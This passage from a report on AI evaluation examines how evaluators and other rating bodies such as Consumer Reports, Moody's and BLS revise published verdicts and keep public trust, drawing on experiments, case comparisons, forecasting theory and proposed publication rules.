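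The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Freitag and colleagues compared people who saw the retraction with people who had no reason to think anything was wrong. In Fetterman and Sassenberg's study, everybody knew that the finding had failed, and only the scientist's response varied. An evaluator that privately discovers its own mistake is in CBC's position, where telling people slightly reduces trust. Once somebody else has publicly shown the mistake, the evaluator is in the position of Fetterman and Sassenberg's scientist, and admitting the mistake is better than denying it.

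That can't explain why Researcher X *gained* from publishing a failure that nobody else knew about. A more likely explanation is that X seemed less at fault. X may have done nothing wrong, since even a careful study can give a result that later fails, whereas CBC admitted that its work had been poor. In the terms used for AI verdicts, X's announcement was close to an evidence update and CBC's was a correction. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that fits this explanation. When a science blogger admitted overstating a study's results, readers thought the blogger less expert but more honest.

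The questions also differed. Freitag and colleagues asked whether CBC would report the news fully, accurately and fairly. A false story is evidence about that, so a small loss of trust may be reasonable. Admitting an error counts for much more when the question is about a scientist's ethics. An evaluator that corrects a faulty scoring program could therefore seem less competent but more honest, and a survey with only one question about trust would not separate the two effects.

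### Stating uncertainty before a reversal

An organisation can also prepare people for a reversal by admitting from the start that its verdict is uncertain. In a November 2020 experiment reported in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective. The others read that it was 50% to 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then learned that the most reliable research put the figure nearer 40%.

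The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. Trust fell in both groups after the new research, but it fell more among people who had heard the precise figure (*d* = 0.34). Their willingness to take the vaccine also fell by a similar margin.

The new figure was outside the 50–70% range, so the cautious announcement was also wrong, but it still protected trust. Participants may have responded to the modest tone without checking the range. An evaluator could exploit this by attaching vague warnings to everything it publishes. A stated range is harder to abuse, because readers can check over many verdicts how often later, better estimates fall inside it.

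Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested a complete reversal in *When evidence changes*. They told 800 people that a health authority had found no link between a new Covid vaccine and heart muscle inflammation, and later that new data showed a link. According to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), the original announcement either expressed no uncertainty, expressed it without a reason, or attributed it to the small number of people vaccinated so far or to the difficulty of tracking patients. Trust fell less when the authority had admitted uncertainty, and explaining the reason did no apparent harm. This is the nearest parallel to an AI evaluator that calls a model safe and then must withdraw that verdict, although the participants were a convenience sample and the authority was fictitious.

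Kreps and Kriner ran five survey experiments on Covid with more than 6,000 Americans. They found that playing down the uncertainty in projections could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but later reversals could shrink that gain or even reduce trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty could also reduce trust in some contexts.

The price seems to depend on the wording. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, using figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Pooled across the four, the effects on trust were:

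| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number (*d*) | Trust in its source (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range beside the estimate | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement that the number could be higher or lower | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A range therefore barely reduced trust in the source. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty.

Van der Bles and colleagues then tested this with 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website. Some had read that unemployment was 3.9%, and others that it was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The second group noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as the first group did. The readers had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians highly, so a less established organisation might do worse. None of these five experiments later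 reversed the figure.

A larger study of Covid statistics, with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries, had similar results. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports that giving a range slightly lowered trust in the numbers but not in their source, while vague wording lowered trust in both. The effect of vague wording on trust in the source is less certain than its effect on trust in the numbers. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, it reduced trust in the source in one study but not in another.

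Before any reversal, stating uncertainty probably makes little difference to trust in the source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect, with null results in 23. They also noted that in some studies the comparison group read a message that claimed certainty, when it should have read one that didn't mention uncertainty.

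In the vaccine experiment, the representative in the precise version said "I can confirm" and promised that restrictions would end, so Batteux and colleagues may have measured the harm of false confidence more than the benefit of admitting uncertainty. Altenmüller and colleagues similarly found that denying doubt did more harm than expressing it did good. An evaluator would still be wise to publish a range, but it shouldn't expect this to earn it extra trust.

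*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts slightly lowered it (*d* = −0.12). An evaluator may therefore lose a little credibility by reporting that its staff disagree about a verdict. That is a poor reason to hide the disagreement, since readers need to know about it to judge how firm the verdict is.

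### Why supporters see bias

People on opposite sides of a dispute often see the same report as biased against their own side. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students American television coverage of the 1982 massacre of Palestinian refugees in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour. They even disagreed about how many references to Israel were favourable, so they seem to have perceived different content as well as judged it by different standards.

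Later research found the effect well beyond that conflict. Hansen and Kim's *Is the Media Biased Against Me?* (2011) combined 34 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between taking a side and seeing the coverage as hostile. Taking a side therefore accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in perceived hostility (0.3² = 0.09), which is enough to produce many sincere complaints.

Complaints from both sides don't prove that an evaluator is fair. A balanced report can draw accusations from opposing camps, but so can a report that favours one of them. If an evaluator lowers a model's score from 70 to 55, the model's supporters may think 55 is unfairly low and its critics may think it is still too generous, whether or not 55 is right.

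People may see the commercial brands they favor as part of who they are. In *The effects of self-brand connections on responses to brand failure* (2012), Cheng, White and Chaplin found that people who felt closely connected to a brand reported lower self-esteem after reading bad news about it, yet still rated it highly. When they also did an unrelated exercise that affirmed their own worth, they lowered their ratings as much as other people did. This suggests that they had kept their ratings high more to protect their self-image than to defend the brand.

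Tesla had sales to protect, which is enough to explain its attacks on Consumer Reports. Attachment to a brand might explain why customers with nothing to gain repeat a company's attacks, and some users of an AI model may react the same way. But distrust isn't always defensive, because a person with good reasons to think highly of a product also has some reason to doubt a source that rates it badly.

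Supporters can also accept a correction and resent whoever made it. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile. Political fact-checks made readers' beliefs more accurate, but those readers trusted the news less and thought the media more biased than people who hadn't read the fact-checks. The reaction was strongest when the fact-check contradicted a false claim that suited the reader's views. An AI evaluator that contradicts a developer's claims is in a similar position, and readers who see it as biased may still have learned from it.

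The effect of stated uncertainty on trust may depend on what readers already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) predicted that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust when the evidence agreed with people's beliefs and would be received better when it didn't. Their results on two topics supported this. If the pattern extends to AI, a model's admirers would dislike a wide interval around a good score but appreciate one around a bad score. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern for migration figures, but they divided readers by their attitude to immigration, not by whether the figure fitted what they believed.

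Who makes the criticism can also matter. In Kreps and Kriner's experiments, criticism from Democratic politicians reduced trust in Covid science more than criticism from Republicans did. People may have given more weight to criticism from politicians they expected to defend the scientists. If so, an accusation of bias from a developer's rival might damage an evaluator more than one from the developer, but nobody has shown this for AI.

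### An experiment on AI evaluators

Applying these findings to AI testing is an inference. The closest experiment is *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, in which people received advice from an artificial agent that then failed. Their trust fell less if the advice had included a statement of how uncertain it was. Trust scores with and without this statement were almost equal before the failure, but differed by 0.43 points after it. This result agrees with the vaccine studies, but the experiment measured trust in the agent, not in an organisation that tests such agents.

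AI evaluators differ from newspapers and health authorities in ways that could change the result. Most people hear about a verdict from a journalist, a developer or a critic and never read the evaluator's own explanation. Evaluators also revise the same figures repeatedly. The experiments on news and vaccines each tested a single reversal, so they can't show whether small losses of trust add up or people get used to revisions.

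A direct test could start with the invented safeguard score of 70. Researchers would recruit regular users of one AI model, users of a rival model and people who use neither, and ask how much they trust a particular evaluator. Everyone would read that the users' model had scored 70, with or without the interval of 64 to 76. A random draw would then assign each person one of these sequels:

- The evaluator publishes nothing more.
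- A critic proves that the score should have been 55, and the evaluator doesn't reply.
- A critic proves it, and the evaluator denies it.
- A critic proves it, and the evaluator admits its mistake.
- The evaluator finds the mistake itself and publishes a correction.
- The evaluator lowers the score to 55 because new evidence has arrived, and says that it made no mistake.

Other participants would see the score rise from 55 to 70. If users of the model call the evaluator biased only when the score falls, and users of the rival do so only when it rises, the cause is probably their loyalties rather than how the evaluator handles revisions. Some participants should learn of the revision only from a developer's hostile post, as many real readers would.

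The researchers should ask participants about the evaluator's competence and honesty separately, immediately and again a month later. They should also measure behaviour, for example by paying participants to predict a model's performance and letting them decide how far to follow the evaluator's next verdict. If some evaluators in the experiment were more accurate than others, the researchers could see whether a correction brings people's reliance on each evaluator closer to what its accuracy justifies.

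The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as CBC's loss of trust, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.12² ≈ 1,090 people.

Detecting an effect as large as the one in the vaccine study would take only about 136 people per group. Testing whether users of the model react differently from other people is harder, because it compares two differences, each with its own noise. Detecting a gap of 0.12 between their reactions would take about 2,180 people in each of four groups, or roughly 8,700 in total for that comparison alone. The researchers should also run a smaller version with officials, journalists and company buyers, who use these verdicts in their work and may judge a correction more like the scientists in Fetterman and Sassenberg's study did.

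## What separates revisions that were believed from those that were not

Each experiment on trust changed one or two things at a time, but real revisions differ in many ways at once. This table compares eleven real revisions. "Who gained" means whoever looked better or did better after the revision.

| Case | Cause | Who found the problem | Delay before disclosure | Old verdict still visible? | Could outsiders check? | Who gained | What followed |
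|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve-fitting mistake, 2026 | Correction | METR doesn't say | 11 days after the record figure | Partly, in a separate note | Yes | Nobody obvious | METR tested its other assumptions too |
| METR's productivity result, 2026 | Product change | METR | Six months after the second trial began | Yes | Yes, both datasets are public | Makers of AI coding tools | Readers reported a reversal METR never claimed |
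| METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic | Product change | Anthropic, which told METR | None | Yes, METR published both versions | Only in part | Anthropic | METR told readers to rely on the original |
| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, 2025 | The first entry wasn't the released model | Outside researchers | Days | Yes, in press reports | Yes, from Meta's fine print | Rival developers | Arena changed its rules, and a wider bias charge followed |
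| Consumer Reports on child seats, 2007 | Correction | The federal road-safety agency | Two weeks after publication | No, the magazine withdrew it | Yes, by repeating the crashes | Makers of the seats | Auction prices returned to earlier levels |
| Consumer Reports on Tesla's brakes, 2018 | Product change | Consumer Reports | Nine days | Yes | Yes, with a car and a track | Tesla | Tesla's chief executive thanked the magazine |
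| Moody's CPDO ratings, 2007–08 | Correction, presented as new evidence | Moody's, after a bank's model disagreed | 16 months, and then through a newspaper | Yes, as if it were still valid | No | Investors who already held the notes | Moody's shares fell 15% in a day |
| S&P's debt forecast, 2011 | Correction | The US Treasury | A day | No | Mostly | The US government, but only on the forecast | The Treasury disputed the downgrade |
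| FDA on varenicline, 2016 | Evidence update | A trial the FDA had ordered | Seven years after the boxed warning | Yes | Yes | Pfizer | Use recovered slowly |
| FDA on hormone therapy, 2025 | Correction and evidence update together | Outside researchers | Years | Partly, further down the label | Partly, as there was no formal hearing | Drugmakers | Demand rose, and critics attacked the process |
| US jobs figures, August 2025 | Evidence update | BLS, from late replies and new seasonal adjustments | One or two months, on schedule | Yes, in an archive | Mostly | Disputed | The president called the figures rigged |

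Very little of this evidence measures belief. The car-seat auctions are the best evidence that people accepted a retraction, and drug use and share prices are weaker signs. For the AI cases, the only evidence is what people said in public.

### Which patterns hold

People across industries complained when a verdict hurt them, whatever the reason for it. Tesla attacked Consumer Reports over an unfavourable forecast and thanked it for a favourable retest. The Treasury disputed S&P's downgrade, and President Trump disputed a weak jobs report. The absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a revision was sound or that readers believed it.

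Withholding information gave critics a second complaint in several cases. Moody's hid its error, S&P's report omitted the original forecast, and Epoch AI had to apologise for being late to disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. But only the Moody's case supports the claim that concealment does far more harm than the original mistake.

A correction seems harder to believe when the organisation changes the number but keeps the conclusion. S&P did this within hours, and its critics doubted that it had reconsidered. Consumer Reports withdrew its whole article, and people appear to have believed it. Outsiders found both mistakes, so who found them can't explain the difference. But these are only two cases, and the Treasury had a much larger stake in S&P's verdict than a parent buying a car seat had in Consumer Reports'.

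In the table, keeping the old verdict visible has no clear relation to whether people believed the revision. BLS kept every estimate visible, and the president attacked it anyway. Consumer Reports withdrew its article, and buyers acted on the withdrawal. BLS's archive mainly helped people who weren't already committed to one side.

It is also unclear what determines the speed of recovery. Car-seat prices recovered much faster than varenicline use, perhaps because the seat ratings had stood for only two weeks and the drug warning for seven years, or perhaps because newspapers covered the seat retraction unusually widely.

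The table includes only cases that somebody documented, often after a dispute, so it omits routine revisions that nobody minded and errors that organisations hid successfully. If 100 organisations each hid a mistake and five were caught, a collection of known cases could include only those five, and concealment would appear to fail every time even though it had worked 95 times. The table therefore can't show that organisations benefit from honesty. With seven features and only eleven cases, it would also be easy to find a coincidental pattern.

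### Why honest revisions shouldn't be predictable

Readers can test a record of revisions without knowing the right answers. If an evaluator says a model has an 80% chance of being safe but expects to say 70% next month, it already has reason to say 70%. An honest forecaster's next revision can be large, but on average it should be zero, given everything the forecaster knows now. A series of forecasts with this property is called a martingale.

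The property also limits how much a forecaster should change its mind. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p). This is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero when the forecaster is certain. They measure movement by squaring each change in p and adding up the squares. For a forecaster who updates correctly,

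expected squared movement = expected fall in p(1 − p).

So a forecaster should change its mind a lot only if it is learning a lot. To see why, call the current probability p and the next one q. A little algebra gives

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, p is already known and q equals p on average, so the expected value is zero.

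At a starting probability of 0.8, the uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the forecaster then learns the truth in one step, it moves to 1 with probability 0.8 and to 0 with probability 0.2. The expected squared movement is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

The result also holds if the forecaster learns only part of the truth. Suppose the probability is now 0.8, and a new test has a 75% chance of moving it to 0.9 and a 25% chance of moving it to 0.5, which averages 0.8. The expected squared movement is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.03. The expected uncertainty afterwards is 0.75 × 0.09 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.13, which is 0.03 less than the 0.16 at the start. This matters for AI because we may never know for certain that a model was safe.

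### One sequence and a long record

A single series of revisions proves little, because 0.16 is only the average total movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that if the truth eventually comes out, an honest forecaster who starts at 0.8 has at most a 5% chance of total movement reaching 0.16/0.05 = 3.2. A more careful version of their argument lowers that threshold to about 2.2. Six swings between 0.8 and 0.2, followed by the final answer, would exceed it, but few evaluators will revise that erratically.

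It is even harder to show from one series that a forecaster is sluggish. An evaluator might give a model an 80% chance of getting through a year without a serious incident, and raise the figure very slightly after each quiet day. If the year ends without an incident, the squared movements add up to only about 0.0001, so the evaluator seems to have learned hardly anything even though it did nothing wrong. In the 20% of cases where an incident happens, the probability drops to zero, which brings the average sum across all cases up to 0.16.

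Over many independent forecasts, such accidents average out. For 200 forecasts that start at 0.8, an honest forecaster's total movement should average 32, and Augenblick and Rabin's most cautious test would reject a total below about 3 or above about 61. With fewer than about 168 forecasts, that test can't detect sluggishness. Their main test needs much less data. They suggest using it only if total movement is at least 3, which an honest forecaster starting at 0.8 would reach after about 19 forecasts on average.

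The researchers applied this test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Forecasters who revised too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports betting market came close to passing the test after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

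To look for favouritism, it is simpler to average an evaluator's revisions for each developer, keeping their signs, than to use the movement test. The movement test detects drift toward or away from 50%, but a biased evaluator may instead drift toward one developer's side. Suppose an evaluator's revisions typically move a score by 10 points in either direction. A single revision of −10 would be unremarkable, but if 16 independent revisions for the same developer averaged −5, the standard error would be 10/√16 = 2.5 points. The average would then be two standard errors below zero, which would justify asking why. Updating too little produces a different pattern, in which an evaluator tends to make several revisions in the same direction, as Löffler's model of slow credit ratings predicts.

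Predictable revisions don't reveal a motive, though. By luck alone, nine revisions in a row would all go in the same direction, as BLS's downward revisions did in 2025, about once in 256 tries. The run is less surprising than that because critics noticed it only after it had started, but by late 2025 a reader could reasonably have expected the next revision to be downward too. BLS's first estimates therefore weren't the best forecasts of its later ones. BLS produces them by a fixed procedure and doesn't adjust them for such a run, so an honest agency could easily have had the same record.

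METR has sometimes told readers which way a better estimate would probably move. In its productivity update, METR (2026) said its new estimates were probably a lower bound on how much AI was speeding up those developers. Besides those who withheld tasks from the trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR didn't have enough information to correct the estimates.

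METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is a harder case. Most of the alternative methods that METR (2026) tried lowered the figure, so METR knew that future revisions would probably lower it too, but it kept the old method. This makes models easier to compare, but the published figure is no longer METR's best guess.

### Estimates that aren't probabilities

Unlike probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%, time horizons and jobs totals have no upper limit. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of such estimates, however much they vary, could come from an honest forecaster if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. The test therefore needs a measure of uncertainty for each estimate. With that measure, the expected squared revision should equal the expected fall in the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

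METR's confidence intervals make a rough version of this test possible. When METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 of its task suite, GPT-5's interval went from 68–281 minutes to 117–480 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is about ln(upper/lower)/3.92, which gives 0.362 before and 0.360 after. New evidence about the same quantity should then have moved the estimate by about

√(0.362² − 0.360²) ≈ 0.04,

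or 4%. It actually rose by 55%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval narrowed so much that a typical revision would have been a factor of 1.65, but the estimate rose by only 11%.

METR's estimate for GPT-5 changed a lot, but METR became hardly any more certain about it. We would expect this if the new tasks measured something slightly different, as METR thinks they probably do. Comparing the size of the change with the gain in certainty is only a rough test, because METR's intervals describe sampling error and not its beliefs. But it shows how readers might distinguish a method change from an evidence update without relying on the evaluator's label.

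### Why a reasonable supporter may distrust a true report

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) explains why people may rationally distrust accurate news. Readers don't know how good a source is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports agree with what they already believe. If a stranger reports something very unlikely, the report may be true, but the stranger is also more likely to be unreliable.

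Take a reader who is 90% sure that a model is safe. The reader thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be 90% accurate or to be guessing. If the evaluator is accurate, it will call the model unsafe with probability

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The first term covers an unsafe model and a right verdict, and the second covers a safe model and a wrong verdict. A guessing evaluator says "unsafe" half the time. After an "unsafe" verdict, the reader's belief that the evaluator is accurate should therefore fall from 50% to

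0.5 × 0.18 / (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 26%.

A reader with no prior view expects either kind of evaluator to say "unsafe" half the time, so that reader's trust stays at 50%. The supporter and the neutral reader now disagree about the evaluator, even though both saw the same verdict and reasoned correctly. The supporter still lowers their estimate of the chance that the model is safe, from 90% to 79%.

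A revision changes the result. Suppose the evaluator first says "safe" and then "unsafe", and the reader treats these as two independent tests. An accurate evaluator will produce that sequence with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whether or not the model is safe, compared with 0.25 for a guesser. These are the two readers' beliefs:

| | Reader 90% sure the model is safe | Reader with no prior view |
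|---|---|---|
| Evaluator is accurate, before any verdict | 50% | 50% |
| Evaluator is accurate, after "unsafe" alone | 26% | 50% |
| Evaluator is accurate, after "safe" then "unsafe" | 26% | 26% |
| Model is safe, after "unsafe" alone | 79% | 30% |
| Model is safe, after "safe" then "unsafe" | 90% | 50% |

If the evaluator can show that its first verdict came from a broken test, readers should ignore that verdict and use only the second. In this example, the explanation would bring the neutral reader's trust back up from 26% to 50%, minus any trust lost because the evaluator ran a broken test. It wouldn't improve the supporter's trust, but it would make the supporter less sure that the model is safe. So an explanation can change what people believe about the model even if those who most dislike the verdict still distrust the evaluator.

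In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, this distrust also gives a news outlet that wants to seem accurate a reason to slant its reports toward what its audience already believes. An AI evaluator could likewise gain credibility by finding danger if most of its readers expect it, or by finding none if most of its readers are developers. This incentive is weaker when readers later learn the truth for themselves. If the AI model in the example turns out to be unsafe, the supporter's belief that the evaluator is accurate should rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. Gentzkow and Shapiro also predict that competition between independent sources can reduce the slant.

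The car-seat retraction fits this model fairly well. Most parents had no strong views about particular seats, so they had little reason to distrust Consumer Reports when it changed its verdict, and the road-safety agency had provided independent evidence. The jobs figures fit less well. The model can explain why someone confident in the economy would doubt a weak report, but that person would doubt BLS's accuracy, whereas Trump accused it of dishonesty. The model also doesn't explain why pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students disagreed about how many favourable references the same news coverage contained.

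### Why established experts change their minds too little

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers' existing beliefs tempt a source to slant its verdicts. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) describes a temptation that comes from the expert's own past. In their model, a manager repeatedly decides how much to invest in a project as new information arrives. Others can't see how good the manager's information is, so they judge it by how the investment changes.

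At first, a large departure from what everyone expected makes a manager seem well informed, so managers exaggerate how far their views differ. Later, a large change suggests that their earlier decisions were wrong, so they change course too little, even when they have good new information. Both distortions come from wanting to look competent, and can occur without anyone taking a bribe or favouring a client.

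Moody's handling of its CPDO ratings fits Prendergast and Stole's model most closely, because changing the ratings would have exposed an earlier mistake. But the model doesn't include the committee's worries about investors and a competitor. It also doesn't let managers relabel their changes, as Moody's did when it later disguised the correction as a response to the market. Slow changes to credit ratings fit the model too, although Moody's says its customers want stability, which alone could cause the same delays.

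The model fits the other organisations less well. Consumer Reports was more than 70 years old when it retracted its car-seat article, and METR lowered its record figure within two weeks of publishing it. BLS revises on a schedule, so its staff can't protect their reputation by skipping a revision. These cases also provide no good evidence that new evaluators exaggerate to get noticed.

Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, shows that a change of mind can be a good sign if able experts' information improves faster than other experts' does. In the model, an expert of unknown ability gets two pieces of information, the second better than the first, and reports after each. Everyone later learns the truth. Able experts start with better information. If theirs also improves faster, less able experts have less confidence in the second piece, and more reason to repeat their first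 report and hope it was right.

Suppose an able evaluator's first test is right 60% of the time and its second 90% of the time. The two tests will disagree 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9). A weak evaluator's first test is no better than a coin toss, so its tests disagree half the time. If both evaluators report honestly, changing its verdict makes an evaluator look slightly worse. But if the weak one hides half of its disagreements, it publicly changes its verdict only 25% of the time. A reader who began with even odds should then be 63% confident that an evaluator that changed its verdict is the able one (0.42/(0.42 + 0.25)).

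This effect is strongest when decisions depend heavily on accuracy, because the reward for being consistently right is then especially large and weak experts are more willing to gamble on it. If weak experts' information improves faster, Li finds instead that both kinds of expert repeat their first report, which makes the second report useless.

Li also compares ways of collecting the reports. Asking only for a final report removes the expert's temptation to look consistent, but loses the information in the first report. Asking for both reports at the end doesn't help, because the expert can give the final answer twice. The first report is useful only if the expert has to commit to it before seeing the later evidence. Sequential reports work better when a decision needs a very precise estimate, and a single final report works better when it is enough to know which answer is more likely.

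Li's model fits METR better than Prendergast and Stole's does, because METR keeps improving its tests and has been willing to change its figures. But readers can draw Li's favourable conclusion only if they know roughly how quickly good and bad evaluators improve. They also need to learn the truth eventually, which is much easier with a company's profits than with the safety of an AI model that its developer replaces within months.

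Laboratory evidence suggests that these models are too pessimistic about experts. In an experiment by Meloso and co-authors, many people reported truthfully even when they could have gained by misreporting. The participants who judged those reports mistook accuracy for honesty, which weakened the temptation to misreport. Outside the laboratory, the same mistake could hurt an honest evaluator, because readers who learn that a verdict was wrong may conclude that the evaluator lied.

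## Publication rules for revised AI evaluations

An evaluator accused of lying can defend itself much better if it has already published what it tested, how sure it was and what would change its mind. Existing standards for AI evaluators focus on independence, access and sound testing, and few clearly provide for revising a published result.

### Existing standards and laws

METR helped to launch the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. METR's staff also contributed to the forum's standard, AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). SecureBio, a member that helped to write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It discloses its funding and which versions of a model it could test, keeps control of its analysis, and tells readers whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

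SecureBio then lists practices that go beyond AEF-1, including publishing errata if it discovers "errors or changes in opinion", a phrase that covers both corrections and evidence updates. AEF-1 probably doesn't require errata, since SecureBio presents this practice as an addition.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance describes its member companies' practices rather than setting rules, so it doesn't require anyone to revise a verdict. It does explain why old results are hard to recheck. An assessor who repeats a test may find a mistake in the original, but needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often difficult to get.

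The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) comes closer to a revision rule. The network recommends that evaluators who adjust a test in several rounds should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This was written for tuning a test, but it would work just as well for changing a method after publication. The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help evaluators decide when a new score justifies a new rating.

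Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. In its overview of American laws, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but it lists no duty to correct an audit after publication. The next year's audit would replace a faulty one, but the same paper puts the average gap between leading labs' releases at about two months, so an error could remain uncorrected through six new model releases.

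Other states' laws could make uncorrected errors more harmful. Connecticut's pilot programme lets companies that pass an evaluation use it as "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so a mistaken pass could influence a lawsuit. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete, which would prevent future mistakes but leave its old verdicts in place.

Kalkar and colleagues offer the fullest plan for revision. A company would fix the problem or dispute the findings, the evaluator would retest, and any unresolved dispute would stay visible in the record. No law requires this yet.

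### At first publication

Before publishing a verdict, evaluators need to set many of the rules that will make a later revision believable. The label "Proposal" marks a rule that is not based on settled practice in AI testing.

| Rule | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number each version of the test and the verdict | Moderate. METR's version numbers keep results from old and new tasks apart | Almost none |
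| Name the exact model, settings, filters and test dates | Strong. Meta's Arena entry wasn't the model it released, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by 28 points within weeks | The developer has to identify its versions |
| Give the uncertainty as a numerical range | Moderate. In experiments, a range cost the source little trust, and one softened a later reversal | More test runs |
| State what findings would change the verdict (proposal) | Weak. S&P published its debt scenarios too late to convince sceptics | The evaluator may choose a bad condition and have to explain why it is dropping it |
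| Set a date for a recheck (proposal) | Weak. BLS's schedule stops it from choosing when to revise, but didn't stop the charge of rigging | A second test |

Evaluators should state which version of a model their verdict describes, not just the model's name. SecureBio asks developers for one version close to what the public will use and another without safety filters, because testing each answers a different question. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that evaluators should explain what the test is for and what sort of user it imitates, since a result for ordinary users may not hold for skilled attackers.

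When an evaluator states what would change its verdict, the statement has to be specific enough that readers could tell if the evaluator broke it. "We will raise the rating to moderate if the model solves 20% of our hidden tasks" meets this standard, while "We will reconsider if new evidence emerges" is too vague to be useful. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* is a partial precedent, as it has assessors fix their scenarios and scoring criteria before they see a system's answers. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want evaluators to record a plan before testing and to report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. An evaluator can still change its plan, but readers will be able to see the change.

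Scheduled rechecks reduce the bias that comes from rechecking only surprising results. Each quarter, an evaluator could recheck some old verdicts chosen at random, along with any that look doubtful or have serious consequences. If the errors in the random group favour no company but those in the hand-picked group all count against one company, the evaluator's choice of which verdicts to doubt is probably biased.

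### The company's comments, redactions and funding

The evaluator should give the company a fixed time to comment before publishing a verdict or a revision. It should then publish on the set date, whether or not the company agrees, with the company's reply beside the verdict. Ten working days seems reasonable, or two for an urgent danger, though both numbers are proposals. UMass Chan follows the same principle by letting applicants correct facts but not control ratings. OpenAI's contracts depart from it by requiring assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish.

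The best support for asking the company for comment is the car-seat retraction, because Consumer Reports had avoided consulting people who could have told it that the test sled was too fast. That is one case, and it supports consulting experts more than consulting the manufacturer. The comment period delays the verdict and gives the company time to prepare its publicity. It also gives insiders early knowledge of news that could move the share price, which is a reason to keep the period short.

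If a company fixes a problem while commenting on a finding, the evaluator should publish both the original finding and the update, as METR did in its May review of Anthropic. Evaluators should use the same process for favorable and unfavorable revisions, including those that move a rival down the ranking.

SecureBio doesn't let developers redact results to hide poor performance. For each redaction an evaluator does allow, readers need to know who asked for it, the general reason, and whether the conclusion depends on the missing text. METR's November assessment supports disclosing this, since readers could at least tell which conclusions rested on hidden evidence, but nobody has measured whether this made them trust METR more. The drawback is that an evaluator must sometimes admit that the public can't check its most important claim.

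The funding statement should cover free services as well as money. METR, for example, lists its donors and discloses that AI companies give it access and tokens. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess. The evaluator should update the statement with every revision, because its finances may have changed since the first verdict, as Arena's did when it began selling evaluations to developers. Epoch AI's apology over FrontierMath is good evidence that late disclosure causes trouble. Early disclosure takes little effort, though it may deter some donors.

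### When the verdict changes

| Rule | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the cause, and separate mixed causes | Moderate. The FDA announced two different kinds of change to hormone warnings together, which made both harder to judge | Extra runs to separate the effects |
| Put the old and new verdicts side by side | Strong for checking, weak for trust. BLS's archive let outsiders test the charge of rigging but didn't persuade the president | Some people will go on quoting the old figure |
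| Rescore every developer's affected models | Moderate. METR did this after its curve-fitting mistake | Low for saved replies, high if the evaluator must rerun the test |
| Announce any change above a preset size (proposal) | Weak. American law doesn't define a "significant" error in a credit rating model, which leaves agencies some discretion | Some false alarms |
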